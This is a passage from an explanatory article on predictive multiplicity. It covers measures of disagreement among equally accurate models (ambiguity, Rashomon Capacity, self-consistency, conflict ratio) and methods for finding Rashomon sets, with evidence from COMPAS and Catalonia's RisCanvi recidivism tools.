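The measure also works on verdicts, if each verdict counts as a probability of 0 or 1. All five borrowers with conflicting verdicts then have a capacity of 2 and everyone else has 1, so the share of people with a capacity of 2 equals the ambiguity. With more than two classes, the capacity of the verdicts also shows how many different classes the models choose for a person. If two models give three classes the probabilities (0.49, 0.51, 0) and (0.51, 0.49, 0), the capacity of the scores is close to 1. The capacity of the verdicts is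 2 out of a possible 3, because the models choose different classes and neither chooses the third. Hsu and Calmon recommend reporting both versions.

### Self-consistency and the conflict ratio

None of these measures shows how the models divide on a person, whether four to one or three to two. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, proposed one that does. Self-consistency uses verdicts and describes one person. It is the probability that two models drawn at random give that person the same verdict. If B models return B₀ verdicts of one kind and B₁ of the other,

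self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

Three of the five models deny Ben a loan and two approve it. Four of the ten possible pairs of models agree about him, so his self-consistency is 0.4. Only M2 denies Emil, so six pairs agree about him and his self-consistency is 0.6.

Cooper and colleagues derived the measure from statistical variance by removing the penalties for errors, so it reflects only whether models agree or disagree. They trained all their models with one procedure on different samples of the data, and did not require each model to perform within a tolerance of a baseline. Singh and Castillo extended the definition to Rashomon sets and to any other finite set of models.

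Self-consistency is lowest when the models split as evenly as possible. This minimum is about 0.5 for a large set, 0.495 for the 101 models that Cooper and colleagues typically train, 0.4 for five models and zero for two. Values from sets of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

The conflict ratio expresses the same split more simply. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, define it as the share of models that vote with the minority on one person:

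conflict ratio = min(n₀, n₁) / (n₀ + n₁)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of models that return each verdict. It is 0 if the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. In a set of K models, a conflict ratio of r corresponds to a self-consistency of 1 − 2r(1 − r)K/(K − 1), so the two measures always rank people in the same order. The conflict ratio is easier to explain to someone who has to act on it.

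Frohnapfel and colleagues describe a dataset by its δ-ambiguity, the share of people whose conflict ratio is greater than δ. Here δ is a share of models, whereas Watson-Daniels and colleagues use the same letter for a gap in scores. When δ is 0, δ-ambiguity is the same as ordinary ambiguity, which is 0.5 in the example. Raising δ to 0.3 excludes Emil and Fay, who each have only one dissenting model, and lowers the δ-ambiguity to 0.3.

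*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) defines a related measure, flip probability, that compares models with the ideal verdict instead of the majority's. A person's flip probability is the share of models in the set that disagree with the verdict implied by that person's true probability of the outcome. The true probability is known only in simulations, so an analyst working with real data has to estimate it first.

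The measures for individual people give the following values for the ten borrowers:

| Borrower | Votes to deny | Viable prediction range | Rashomon Capacity | Conflict ratio | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 of 5 | 0.15–0.30 | 1.02 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 3 of 5 | 0.48–0.53 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cleo | 2 of 5 | 0.20–0.80 | 1.21 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Dev | 2 of 5 | 0.35–0.60 | 1.03 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
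| Emil | 1 of 5 | 0.25–0.65 | 1.09 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Fay | 4 of 5 | 0.45–0.70 | 1.03 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Gus | 0 of 5 | 0.10–0.40 | 1.07 | 0 | 1 |
| Hana | 0 of 5 | 0.05–0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| Ivo | 5 of 5 | 0.80–0.95 | 1.03 | 0 | 1 |
| June | 0 of 5 | 0.10–0.20 | 1.01 | 0 | 1 |

Ben and Cleo have the same conflict ratio, but Ben's scores lie within 0.05 of each other and Cleo's are 0.60 apart. Emil's capacity is higher than Dev's, although fewer models disagree with the majority about Emil. Ana has perfect self-consistency, but all five models were wrong about her. None of these measures uses the actual outcome, so they can't distinguish well-founded agreement from a shared mistake.

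### How much disagreement an error rate allows

The limit that accuracy sets on discrepancy, twice the baseline's error rate plus ε, takes only a few lines to prove. When two models give a person opposite verdicts, exactly one of them is wrong. Each disagreement therefore requires an error by one model or the other, and the share of people they disagree about cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If the baseline has an error rate of e₀, any other model in the set has at most e₀ + ε. Hence

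discrepancy ≤ e₀ + (e₀ + ε) = 2e₀ + ε.

With a baseline error of 0.30 and a tolerance of 0.01, discrepancy can be at most 0.61. Marx and colleagues prove the same bound geometrically, treating the outcomes and the two models' predictions as the corners of a triangle. The bound also holds for more than two categories, because when two models disagree, at least one must still be wrong, although both can be.

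For the ten borrowers, the limit is 0.60, but the actual discrepancy is 0.20 because the baseline shares two of its three errors with each of the other models.

Ambiguity has no such ceiling, because different models can disagree about different people. Four models with error rates of 30% are enough to give everyone conflicting predictions, if each person is misclassified by at least one model but not all four.

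Singh and Castillo (2026) approached the question from the other side and asked how little agreement a set of models can have on average. Suppose that r of K models are wrong about a person. The other K − r are right, so r(K − r) pairs of models disagree, out of K(K − 1)/2 pairs in total. Average self-consistency therefore depends on how the errors fall across people. If the average error rate is L, the average number of models that are wrong about a person is μ = KL. Since r(K − r) increases more and more slowly as r approaches K/2, spreading the errors as evenly as possible produces the most disagreement. With f for the fractional part of μ, the result is

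average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [ μ(K − μ) − f(1 − f) ] / [ K(K − 1)/2 ].

If ten models are each wrong about 30% of cases, an average of three models are wrong about each person, so μ is 3 and f is 0. In the worst case, exactly three models are wrong about each person. Then 3 × 7 = 21 of the 45 pairs of models disagree about each person, and average self-consistency is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. No set of ten models with the same average error rate can have a lower average self-consistency.

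Ten models with an average error rate of 30% can disagree often or never, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. If five models are wrong about each person in 60% of the population, and none are wrong about anyone else, average self-consistency is 0.67. If all ten are wrong about the same 30% of people, it is 1, meaning they never disagree.

For two models with error rates of 30%, the formula gives a minimum self-consistency of 0.40, so they can disagree on up to 60% of people. Marx and colleagues give the same limit at a tolerance of zero. As the number of models grows, the minimum rises toward 0.58, because not every pair in a large set can disagree as much as two models can. The five models in the example have an average self-consistency of 0.74, but it could have been as low as 0.50.

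A developer can calculate the bound before training any models. If the baseline error is 0.30 and the tolerance is 0.01, no model in the Rashomon set is wrong in more than 31% of cases, so any ten of them have an average self-consistency of at least 0.527. This is a worst case, and the models that Singh and Castillo trained for Catalonia agreed far more often. A high error rate is therefore a reason to measure disagreement, but it doesn't show how much disagreement there is.

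### Where the measures mislead

Ganesh and colleagues sort the published measures partly by how they change when the set of models grows or shrinks. The table also includes the δ versions and the conflict ratio.

| Measure | Uses | Describes | When models join the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | verdicts | dataset | never falls |
| Discrepancy | verdicts | dataset | never falls |
| Score ambiguity and discrepancy | scores | dataset | never fall |
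| Viable prediction range | scores | person | never narrows |
| Rashomon Capacity | scores or verdicts | person | never falls |
| Self-consistency | verdicts | person | can rise or fall |
| Conflict ratio | verdicts | person | can rise or fall |
| δ-ambiguity, δ above 0 | verdicts | dataset | can rise or fall |

Because some measures never fall when more models are added, a search that misses some of the models can understate them but not overstate them. The drawback is that a single unusual model can permanently raise them. Ambiguity, for example, counts a person the same whether one model in a thousand disagrees with the rest or the models split evenly.

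Hsu and Calmon describe an extreme case with 1,000 people, in which the models are so flexible that, for each person, one model is wrong about that person and nobody else. Each of these models is 99.9% accurate, and ambiguity is 100%. If the set consists of only these 1,000 models, two drawn at random agree about any given person with a probability of 0.998, although the ambiguity alone would suggest that every verdict was arbitrary.

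Measures based on how the votes divide avoid this, but they depend on how the models are weighted. Suppose the lender retrains the baseline 95 times and each copy gives the same verdicts as the original. Now 98 of the 100 models in the set approve Cleo. Her conflict ratio drops from 0.4 to 0.02 and her self-consistency rises from 0.4 to 0.96, although the lender has learned nothing new about her. Her viable prediction range and the dataset's ambiguity stay the same.

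There is no neutral way to weight the models. Frohnapfel and colleagues point out that a complete list of a Rashomon set treats every model as equally probable, whereas ordinary training tends to produce some models and leave out improbable ones. A conflict ratio based on the complete list describes every model the lender could defend, while one based on repeated training describes the models the lender would probably have ended up with. Both are reasonable measures, but they can differ for the same person.

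Every measure also depends on the error tolerance, ε. Suppose a sixth model makes the same three mistakes as the baseline and also denies Hana, who repaid, giving it an error rate of 40%. The lender would exclude this model at a tolerance of 0.09 but include it at 0.10, which would raise ambiguity from 0.5 to 0.6. Marx and colleagues therefore plot ambiguity and discrepancy against all possible tolerances to show whether a small change in ε would greatly change the result. Hsu and Calmon tie ε to the uncertainty in the measured performance. This uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test cases, so a hundred times as many cases would justify a tolerance about a tenth as large.

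The choice of performance metric matters as much. The five models have the same error rate, but M1 has the highest AUC, at 0.83 against 0.75 for each of the others. A lender who judged models by AUC would deploy M1, and with a tolerance of 0.05 no other model would qualify, so ambiguity would fall from 0.5 to zero even though every score stayed the same. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that their results on real data varied considerably with the metric that defined the set, and they recommend using the metric the institution uses to judge its models. Ganesh and colleagues object to defining the set by loss alone and would require similar performance on every metric that matters for the application. Each added requirement can remove models from the set but can't add any, so it can lower ambiguity but not raise it.

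Finally, models that agree about one person can disagree about someone almost identical. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* proposes a measure called "local discrepancy" to detect this. The measure samples points close to the person's data, finds the share of models at each point whose prediction differs from a reference model's prediction for the person, and averages those shares. For example, the models might all agree about a borrower at her stated income, but her local discrepancy could still be high if they would disagree at a slightly different income.

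## How the set of equally accurate models is found

A lender that wants to measure disagreement first has to find the other models, and it has usually trained only one. It can't check every candidate because there are too many. A linear classifier's weights can take infinitely many values, and even decision trees with at most four levels of questions about ten yes-or-no features have more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible forms (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022, *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*). For a few simple kinds of model, an algorithm can cover all the candidates without examining each one. For other kinds, developers train a limited number of models and keep the accurate ones.

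### Exact search for linear classifiers

Marx and colleagues calculate ambiguity one person at a time. For each person in the training data, they look for the most accurate linear classifier that reverses the baseline's prediction for that person. If that classifier's error rate is within ε of the baseline's, the prediction depends on the choice of model. If not, no linear classifier within the tolerance reverses the prediction, because every other one that does makes at least as many errors.

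Suppose the baseline is wrong about 327 of 1,000 people and the tolerance is one percentage point, so another model may make up to 337 errors. The best model that reverses Paul's prediction makes 331 errors, and the best one that reverses Rita's makes 345. Paul's prediction can therefore be reversed within the tolerance, while Rita's could be reversed only if the tolerance were raised to, say, two points. Running one search for each of the 1,000 people gives the ambiguity at every tolerance.

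Each search is an integer program, an optimization problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Each person has a variable that equals 1 if the classifier gets that person wrong and 0 otherwise, and the solver searches for the classifier weights that minimize the sum of these variables, which is the number of errors. It tracks the fewest errors of any classifier found so far and a proven lower limit on the errors any classifier can make. When the two numbers are equal, the solver has found the exact minimum.

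If the solver runs out of time before it settles every case, it gives only a range for ambiguity. For example, if it finds a qualifying classifier for 40 people out of 100, proves that none exists for 50 and leaves 10 undecided, ambiguity is between 40% and 50%. Marx and colleagues allowed six hours per dataset for these searches and started each one from the best suitable classifier that earlier searches had found.

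Discrepancy requires a different search, because a classifier chosen to reverse one person's prediction may leave almost all the others unchanged. The solver looks for the classifier that agrees with the baseline on as few people as possible while staying within the tolerance ε, and it has to repeat the search for each value of ε.

Both searches count errors directly, whereas ordinary training minimizes a smoother substitute, such as log-loss, because that is much easier. Marx and colleagues warn that models with a nearly optimal substitute loss can differ a lot from models with a nearly optimal error rate, so a search based on the substitute could overestimate or underestimate disagreement. They also use integer programming to find the baseline, so that disagreement can't arise merely because the baseline was poor.

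### Listing every good decision tree

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives a verdict at the end of each path, which is called a leaf. Xin and colleagues wrote an algorithm, TreeFARMS, that lists every tree in the Rashomon set, provided that the trees are small and all the features are yes-or-no. It judges a tree by its error rate plus a penalty, λ, for each leaf:

objective = error rate + λ × number of leaves

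TreeFARMS finds the tree with the lowest objective, then keeps every tree whose objective is at most (1 + ε) times that value. This relative tolerance applies to size as well as accuracy. If the best tree has an error rate of 32% and three leaves, and λ is 0.01, its objective is 0.32 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.35. With ε at 0.10, the limit is 0.385. Another tree with three leaves qualifies with an error rate of up to 35.5%, but a tree with six leaves qualifies only if its error rate is 32.5% or less.

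The algorithm builds trees piece by piece and discards unfinished ones that cannot qualify. Suppose a partly built tree has four leaves, and the leaves that are already final misclassify 35% of all people. Even if the rest of the tree made no mistakes, the objective would be at least 0.39, so the algorithm drops this tree and every larger tree grown from it. It can often drop trees sooner by counting unavoidable errors. If two people have identical features but different outcomes, any tree must be wrong about one of them.

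On Monk2, a small test dataset, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a Bayesian method that samples trees found 488 distinct ones. Other common methods, such as random forests, found about 20,000. Most of the trees these methods found were not good enough to belong to the set. Xin and colleagues concluded that such methods find "at best a tiny sliver of the Rashomon set".

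A full list can be impractically long. The news organization ProPublica published data on defendants scored by COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in US courts. With a leaf penalty of 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%, these data produce about 10¹² trees. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) point out in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* that users rarely know the right tolerance in advance, and that too large a value can generate billions of trees.

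The SORTD algorithm lists decision trees from best to worst, so a user can stop at any time and still have every tree up to the tolerance reached. A tree's objective is the sum of its two branches' objectives, so for a given first question, the best tree combines the best left branch with the best right branch. The next best tree replaces one of these with the second-best branch for that side. SORTD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS, but it doesn't reduce the number of trees in the set.

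The number of trees also overstates their variety, because two trees can apply the same tests in a different order and give every possible person the same prediction. To find such duplicates, *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) rewrites each tree as a logical formula and counts the distinct formulas. Duplicates don't affect ambiguity, but a conflict ratio counts each one as a separate model.

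### Retraining

Exact search and full listing are out of reach for large neural networks and most other complex models. The usual alternative is to train many models and compare them. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend the following steps:

1. Find the most accurate model by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. This is the baseline.
2. Train many more models, varying the settings and random seeds.
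3. Vary the training data too, for example by bootstrapping, which means drawing records at random with replacement.
4. Discard every model whose accuracy on test data falls more than ε below the baseline's.

This works for any kind of model, but the result depends on what the developer varies. Ganesh and colleagues list many choices that can change a model's predictions, including how developers filter the data, which features and type of model they use, and how they choose the final model. Developers make some of these choices deliberately, some by convention and some arbitrarily. A developer who changes only the random seed varies an arbitrary choice but keeps every conventional one the same. Ganesh and colleagues similarly criticize much of the research on multiplicity for considering only one kind of model or one fixed, already processed dataset.

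### Estimates that need less retraining

Training hundreds of large networks takes a lot of computation. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) describes how to make many models from a single trained network. Dropout switches off a random part of a network. Developers normally use it during training to keep the network from fitting noise. This method applies it after training instead. Switching off a different part each time gives a slightly different model, and the method keeps the models whose loss stays within the tolerance.

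The dropout rate, p, controls how much performance suffers. For a form of linear regression, the paper proves that the expected increase in squared error over a model whose weights are all multiplied by 1 − p is proportional to p(1 − p). A rate of 1% therefore increases the expected error about a ninth as much as a rate of 10%. The method ran 20 to 5,000 times faster than alternatives such as retraining.

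Hsu and Calmon's alternative also starts from one trained network. It adjusts the weights to push one person's score toward each possible class, as far as the tolerance allows. The method searches directly for that person's most extreme scores, but it requires more training for each person.

The dropout paper treats a higher estimate of multiplicity as better, because an incomplete set of models can only understate measures such as ambiguity. By this standard, dropout outperformed the methods it was compared with. But Ganesh and colleagues classify it as a local method. All its models are variations on one network, so it could miss a very different network that training from another starting point would reach.

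*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, from September 2026, takes another approach, which still requires retraining but less of it. It gives each case a consistency score:

consistency = |average score − 0.5| − average change in the models' scores when the input changes slightly

If several models give a borrower an average score of 0.80, and small changes to her data move their scores by 0.05 on average, her consistency is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. A low value means another group of models might return a different verdict. The researchers tested whether small groups of models would flag the same cases for human review as a reference set of 100 models. On the task of detecting whether two sentences meant the same thing, most of the improvement in agreement came as the group grew from three models to ten.

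The reference set was narrow, because its 100 models came from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random seed. The formula also doesn't distinguish undecided models from divided ones. Persons E and F from the earlier example both have an average score of 0.5, so they have the same consistency unless their scores react differently to small changes. The consistency score is useful for finding cases that deserve a closer look, but it doesn't measure how much the models disagree.

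### Retraining compared with a complete search

Retraining can miss much of the disagreement that exact search finds. Using exact search on COMPAS data with a tolerance of one percentage point, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17%. When they trained 1,100 logistic regression models instead, they found only 10% and 7%. Those models differed only in how strongly training penalized large weights, so the procedure could not produce most of the linear classifiers within the tolerance.

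Frohnapfel and colleagues used another version of the data, with 12 yes-or-no features. TreeFARMS listed over two million trees, with an ambiguity of 0.52, while 500 retrained trees gave 0.44. Retraining found about five-sixths of the ambiguity, compared with less than a quarter in the earlier study. One likely reason is that the 500 trees were more varied. They differed in depth, splitting rule and random seed, and each was trained on a different random half-size sample of the data. But the two studies also used different kinds of model and different tolerances, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to better retraining.

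The 44% figure covers every linear classifier that a developer could defend, while the 10% figure covers only those that a developer might have reached by adjusting two settings.

### Data, seeds and settings

Frohnapfel and colleagues tested how much varying the training data affects estimates of the conflict ratio. They created artificial data in which half the points lay in a region where the two outcomes were completely mixed. The true conflict ratio was 0.5 for those points and zero for the rest. They then trained decision trees with varying settings and seeds. When 10,000 trees all used the same 8,000 training points, they made similar predictions even in the mixed region, so the estimated conflict ratios were far too low. When each tree was trained on a new sample, the estimates were about right. Bootstrapping gave estimates close to the true ratios with only 200 trees.

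The researchers found a similar pattern when they used census survey data to predict whether people in California had a job. They trained 253 trees for each way of varying the data. Keeping the same 7,000 training records revealed the least disagreement, and leaving out one random feature per tree revealed only slightly more. Bootstrapping, adding noise and drawing new records all revealed more than that. Bootstrapping found even more highly contested people than drawing new records did, perhaps because each bootstrapped tree learned from fewer distinct people. Further experiments with boosted trees and neural networks also supported varying the data.

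In September 2026, Apicella and colleagues ranked sources of randomness in training. On their tabular datasets, the initial weights mattered more than the order of the training data or the dropout pattern, and changing all three together gave about the same result as changing the initial weights alone. On images, the three sources differed much less.

Apicella and colleagues identified initial weights as the largest source of disagreement, while Frohnapfel and colleagues pointed to the data. Apicella and colleagues used the same training records for every network on a given task, so their ranking doesn't cover the effect of new data. Frohnapfel and colleagues varied settings and seeds in the same way throughout and did not rank them. Their main experiments also used decision trees, which have no initial weights. Initial weights can therefore be the largest source of disagreement within training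 while new data adds still more. Neither study compared the two directly, so a developer should vary both if possible.

### Choosing the error tolerance

The studies define "equally accurate" very differently:

| Source | Models | Tolerance | Performance measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues | linear classifiers | 1 point of error | training data |
| Xin and colleagues | decision trees | 10% of the objective in the Monk2 test | training data |
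| Frohnapfel and colleagues | trees for the employment data | 10 points of accuracy | test data |
| Frohnapfel and colleagues | boosted trees and neural networks | 2 points of accuracy | test data |
| Apicella and colleagues | neural networks | 0.1 to 3 points of accuracy | test data |
| *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* | fine-tuned language models | 3 points of error | test data |

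A ten-point gap in accuracy is large. The best decision tree for the employment data was about 78% accurate, so a tree with 68% accuracy still qualified, though few developers would call the two equally good.

A fixed tolerance of one point is easy to understand and to compare across systems, but it ignores how strong the evidence is that one model is worse. A statistical test can take this into account. It needs only the people on whom two models give opposite yes-or-no verdicts, because exactly one model is right about each of them. If the models are equally accurate, each should be right for about half of these people, as in a series of coin tosses.

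The rival model that Marx and colleagues found when calculating discrepancy had a test error of 34.5%, against 33.4% for the baseline. The two disagreed on 15.1% of the test set, or about 162 of 1,076 people. The baseline was therefore right for roughly 87 of them and the rival for roughly 75. A split like that is common in 162 coin tosses, so the test gives no good reason to exclude the rival. With ten times as many people and the same proportions, the split would be about 870 to 750. Coin tosses would rarely produce a split that uneven, so the rival would fail the test even though the gap in error would still be 1.1 points.

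Using a statistical test to choose the set has drawbacks too. A lender with only 50 test cases could hardly tell any two models apart, so nearly all would count as equally good. With a million cases, the test could detect a difference too small for the lender to care about. The test also allows a larger gap in errors between models that disagree more often. A gap of 12 errors is unremarkable when two models disagree about 162 people, but it is strong evidence of a difference in accuracy when they disagree about only 20 and the errors split 16 to 4. A Rashomon set chosen this way will therefore tend to keep the models that disagree most with the baseline.

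Marx and colleagues suggest basing the tolerance ε on a confidence interval for the model's performance on new data, or on a theoretical limit on how far that performance can fall below training performance. Either could justify a tolerance above or below one point. Since no single value is clearly right, a plot of disagreement against the tolerance should extend at least to the largest performance gap that the data can't distinguish from chance. The exact choice sometimes matters little. For example, Apicella and colleagues found that ambiguity among networks trained on CIFAR-10 leveled off at moderate tolerances.

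### What a narrow search can miss

A developer can report low disagreement without falsifying anything, by searching narrowly for equally accurate models. In the example of ten borrowers, the full set of five models has an ambiguity of 0.5. A lender who found only the baseline and M1 would report 0.2, and adding M4 would raise this to 0.3. On the COMPAS data, a developer who tried only the 1,100 logistic regression models could truthfully report an ambiguity of 10%. Keeping the training data fixed, training only a few models or setting a very small tolerance would also lower the reported figure. A developer may do this unintentionally, because a narrow search takes the least effort.

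Disagreement is much easier to prove than to rule out. A single equally accurate model that reverses a verdict proves that the verdict is contested, and anyone with the data can check that model's accuracy and verdict. Failing to find one proves much less, because the search may have missed it. Suppose that 1% of training runs would produce an equally accurate model that reverses a particular applicant's verdict. The chance that 100 independent runs all fail to produce one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 500 runs, the chance falls below 1%. But if such a model exists and the training procedure can't produce it, more runs won't find it.

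Marx and colleagues therefore advise against using retraining to certify that there is no multiplicity. Exact search can certify this, but only for a particular kind of model, dataset and tolerance. Even if it proves that no linear classifier within one point of the baseline's accuracy would approve an applicant, a decision tree with the same accuracy might still approve her, and so might a linear classifier that uses one more fact about her.

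## Evidence from recidivism prediction

Courts and prisons use predictions of reoffending when deciding whom to release, so disagreement between equally accurate models can affect a person's freedom. Three studies have measured this disagreement in detail, and their main results seem hard to reconcile. Two report that equally accurate models give conflicting predictions for around half of US defendants, while the third reports that models for Catalan prisoners agree 91% of the time.

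### Verdicts in eight US datasets

Marx and colleagues built eight datasets from ProPublica's COMPAS data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, and two US Department of Justice studies, one of felony defendants in large urban counties and one of prisoners released in 1994. Each dataset has between 5,380 and 114,522 records and 18 to 22 features. The outcome is either a new arrest (for any crime, a violent crime or a drug offense) or a failure to appear in court. The researchers duplicated records with the rarer outcome until both outcomes were equally common, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%. Their baseline models had training error rates between 31.0% and 37.7%.

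At a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets. Accuracy can't explain this spread, because the error rates are so similar that the limit on discrepancy lies between 63% and 76% in every dataset. The researchers also used the same method throughout, so much of the spread probably reflects the prediction problems themselves, although some may arise because large datasets are harder to search fully in the time they allowed.

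The earlier exact-search figures of 44% ambiguity and 17% discrepancy come from the COMPAS data for any rearrest. The models' accuracy limited discrepancy to 66%, so the competing model that differed most from the baseline disagreed with it on about a quarter as many people as the limit allowed.

Marx and colleagues show the models that disagree about one of these defendants. The baseline predicts a rearrest, while a second model, with the same error rates on both training and test data, predicts none. In the baseline, being 25 or younger adds 0.5 points to the total and having at least two prior offenses adds 16.4. In the second model, they add 10.3 and 19.8. Breaking such ties by looking for the most equal accuracy for African-Americans and other groups would still leave a court with a choice, because the researchers found 102 competing models that came within one point of the best on that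 criterion too.

### Scores for the same defendants

Watson-Daniels and colleagues used logistic regression to predict rearrest in the COMPAS data, and compared risk scores instead of yes-or-no predictions. For 51.4% of people, at least one model within the tolerance changed the estimated risk by 20 percentage points or more. In their example, a court sorts defendants into four bands, with cutoffs at 10%, 20% and 30%, so a change of only 10 points would move anyone in the lowest three bands into a different one.

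Discrepancy was 5.4%, so no single competing model moved many scores that far. Marx and colleagues found a competing model that reversed 17% of yes-or-no predictions. The two sets of models differ, but a likely reason for the gap is that many of those reversals involved small score changes near the cutoff.

Both studies used a tolerance of "1%", but the second study's was looser. Its baseline logistic regression had a log-loss of 0.612, compared with about 0.69 for a model that gave everyone the average risk. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore allows models to lose about an eighth of the baseline's improvement over average-risk predictions. Marx and colleagues' baseline had an error rate 17.3 percentage points lower than guessing, so a one-point tolerance allows models to lose about a seventeenth of that improvement.

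The search method also affects how much disagreement researchers find, even with the same data and tolerance. Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021), in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, tried two fast approximate searches on a version of the COMPAS data with 5,287 people and seven features. The search modeled on the exact search for discrepancy found conflicting decisions for 12% of people, while the one modeled on the exact search for ambiguity found them for 50%. These results are reasonably close to the 17% and 44% from exact search.

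### Which groups face more disagreement

For violent rearrest, Marx and colleagues found that 72.9% of African-Americans could receive conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of Caucasians. A small sample does not explain the gap, because black defendants were the largest group in the data behind ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The violent-crime sample of 4,020 people included 1,918 black and 1,459 white defendants.

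How the researchers balanced the data may have affected which people received conflicting predictions. Violent rearrest is rare in this dataset, which Watson-Daniels and colleagues list as having 13 people with a violent rearrest for every 100 without one. Duplicating the rearrest cases until both outcomes are equally common has the same effect as treating a missed violent rearrest as nearly eight times as bad as a false alarm. The cutoff for predicting violent rearrest is then a risk of about 12%, and models could disagree about different people at another cutoff. Marx and colleagues report that balancing had a negligible effect on their measures, but they don't give results by race for this check.

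For rearrest of any kind, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found the opposite order. At least one competing model changed the score by 20 points or more for 39% of African-Americans, 49% of Caucasians and 98% of Hispanics. Which group is more affected by the disagreement therefore depends on the outcome being predicted and on whether one counts verdicts or scores.

The Hispanic group is small. Of the 6,172 people in ProPublica's general sample, 3,175 were black and 2,103 were white, so at most 894 were Hispanic. Predictions for small groups depend more on which model is chosen, because errors in those groups barely affect overall performance. If 500 of 5,380 people belong to a minority, a model that makes 50 more errors within that group raises its error rate there by 10 points but raises the overall error rate by only 0.9 points, which is within a one-point tolerance. Watson-Daniels and colleagues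 saw this effect in artificial data with two groups whose features followed different patterns. When the majority was ten times as large as the minority, ambiguity was much higher in the minority.

The 98% figure is still hard to explain. The models that Marx and colleagues print for the rearrest data use age, sex, current charge and criminal record, but not race. Watson-Daniels and colleagues list a dataset with the same name, size and number of features. If the datasets are the same, two people with the same values for these features get the same score whatever their ethnicity, so predictions for Hispanics could be contested twice as often as those for Caucasians only if the two groups differed greatly on those features. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), a law review study of Hispanic defendants in ProPublica's data, found that they had fewer prior offenses than non-Hispanics but did not differ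 significantly in age or sex. Someone should recompute the 98% figure before a court or legislature relies on it.

### Research models and the deployed tool

These US results come from models the researchers trained on features taken from ProPublica's records, not from COMPAS itself. COMPAS's general scale uses about two dozen items, including drug problems, employment and school grades. The software turns them into a score from 1 to 10, and then into low (1–4), medium (5–7) or high risk (8–10). The 44% is therefore the share of predictions that depend on the choice among linear models built from the ProPublica features, not the share of COMPAS ratings that would have changed if the company had made other choices.

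Studies of COMPAS, the deployed tool, have mostly measured how well its ratings match actual outcomes. *The Biased Algorithm*, for example, found that among people rated high risk, 57% of Hispanics and 75% of non-Hispanics reoffended within two years. This is evidence that one model works less well for one group, and it would hold even if every equally accurate model agreed with COMPAS.

### RisCanvi and its possible replacements

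Singh and Castillo's study is closer to a deployed tool, RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons have used since 2009. RisCanvi is a logistic regression with 43 features, 23 of which can change during a sentence, such as education or family support. Singh and Castillo assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's current training data. They counted people as recidivists if they returned to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release. This is a stricter outcome than rearrest, which also depends on whom the police choose to arrest.

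They then trained possible replacements for RisCanvi. Each one adds up whole-number points, none of them negative, so a worse record never lowers a prisoner's predicted risk. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of recidivists and non-recidivists that a model classifies correctly. Among models within one percentage point of the best balanced accuracy they had found, they searched for those whose error rates differed least between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Ten runs of this search produced 78 models.

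The researchers tested the pool on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models drawn at random made the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. The models' average error rate was probably around 35%, as it was for the models the search started from. If so, Singh and Castillo's bound would have allowed average agreement as low as 54%. Agreement was much higher because the models mostly made the same mistakes, even though the points they gave to each feature varied considerably.

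For the roughly 30% of people on whom the models were not unanimous, average agreement between pairs of models works out to about 70%. The same figure would result if 14 of the 78 models dissented on each of these people. A clear majority of models therefore probably agreed on most of the contested prisoners, and the conflicts were concentrated near the cutoff.

A wider search could still find more disagreement. Singh and Castillo checked random subsets of 5 to 25 models and found similar agreement, but random subsets of a pool should on average agree as much as the whole pool does, so this check can't account for models that the search never found. Some other acceptable model might still reverse the prediction for a particular prisoner.

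### Giving each prisoner the lowest risk

To settle the conflicts, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any model in the pool assigns. In a yes-or-no system, this means predicting recidivism only if all 78 models do. They appeal to the legal principle of *favor rei*, that doubt should be resolved in favor of the defendant. An overestimate of risk harms the prisoner, who usually can't see the scoring rule and so can't show that an equally good one would have been more lenient. The lowest-risk rule applies the most lenient model without requiring the prisoner to appeal. Each assessment still comes from a single model that staff can read.

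The table gives results for people released in 2019. The approximate numbers of people follow from the error rates and the share who were recidivists (29%). An outside audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi with CatBoost, a more complex method built from decision trees.

| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Non-recidivists wrongly flagged | Recidivists missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% (70 people) | 84.3% (460 people) |
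| CatBoost | 63.6% | 70.7% | 46.6% (620) | 12.1% (70) |
| Single points-based models, on average | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% (570) | 17.0% (90) |
| Lowest-risk rule | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% (370) | 31.1% (170) |

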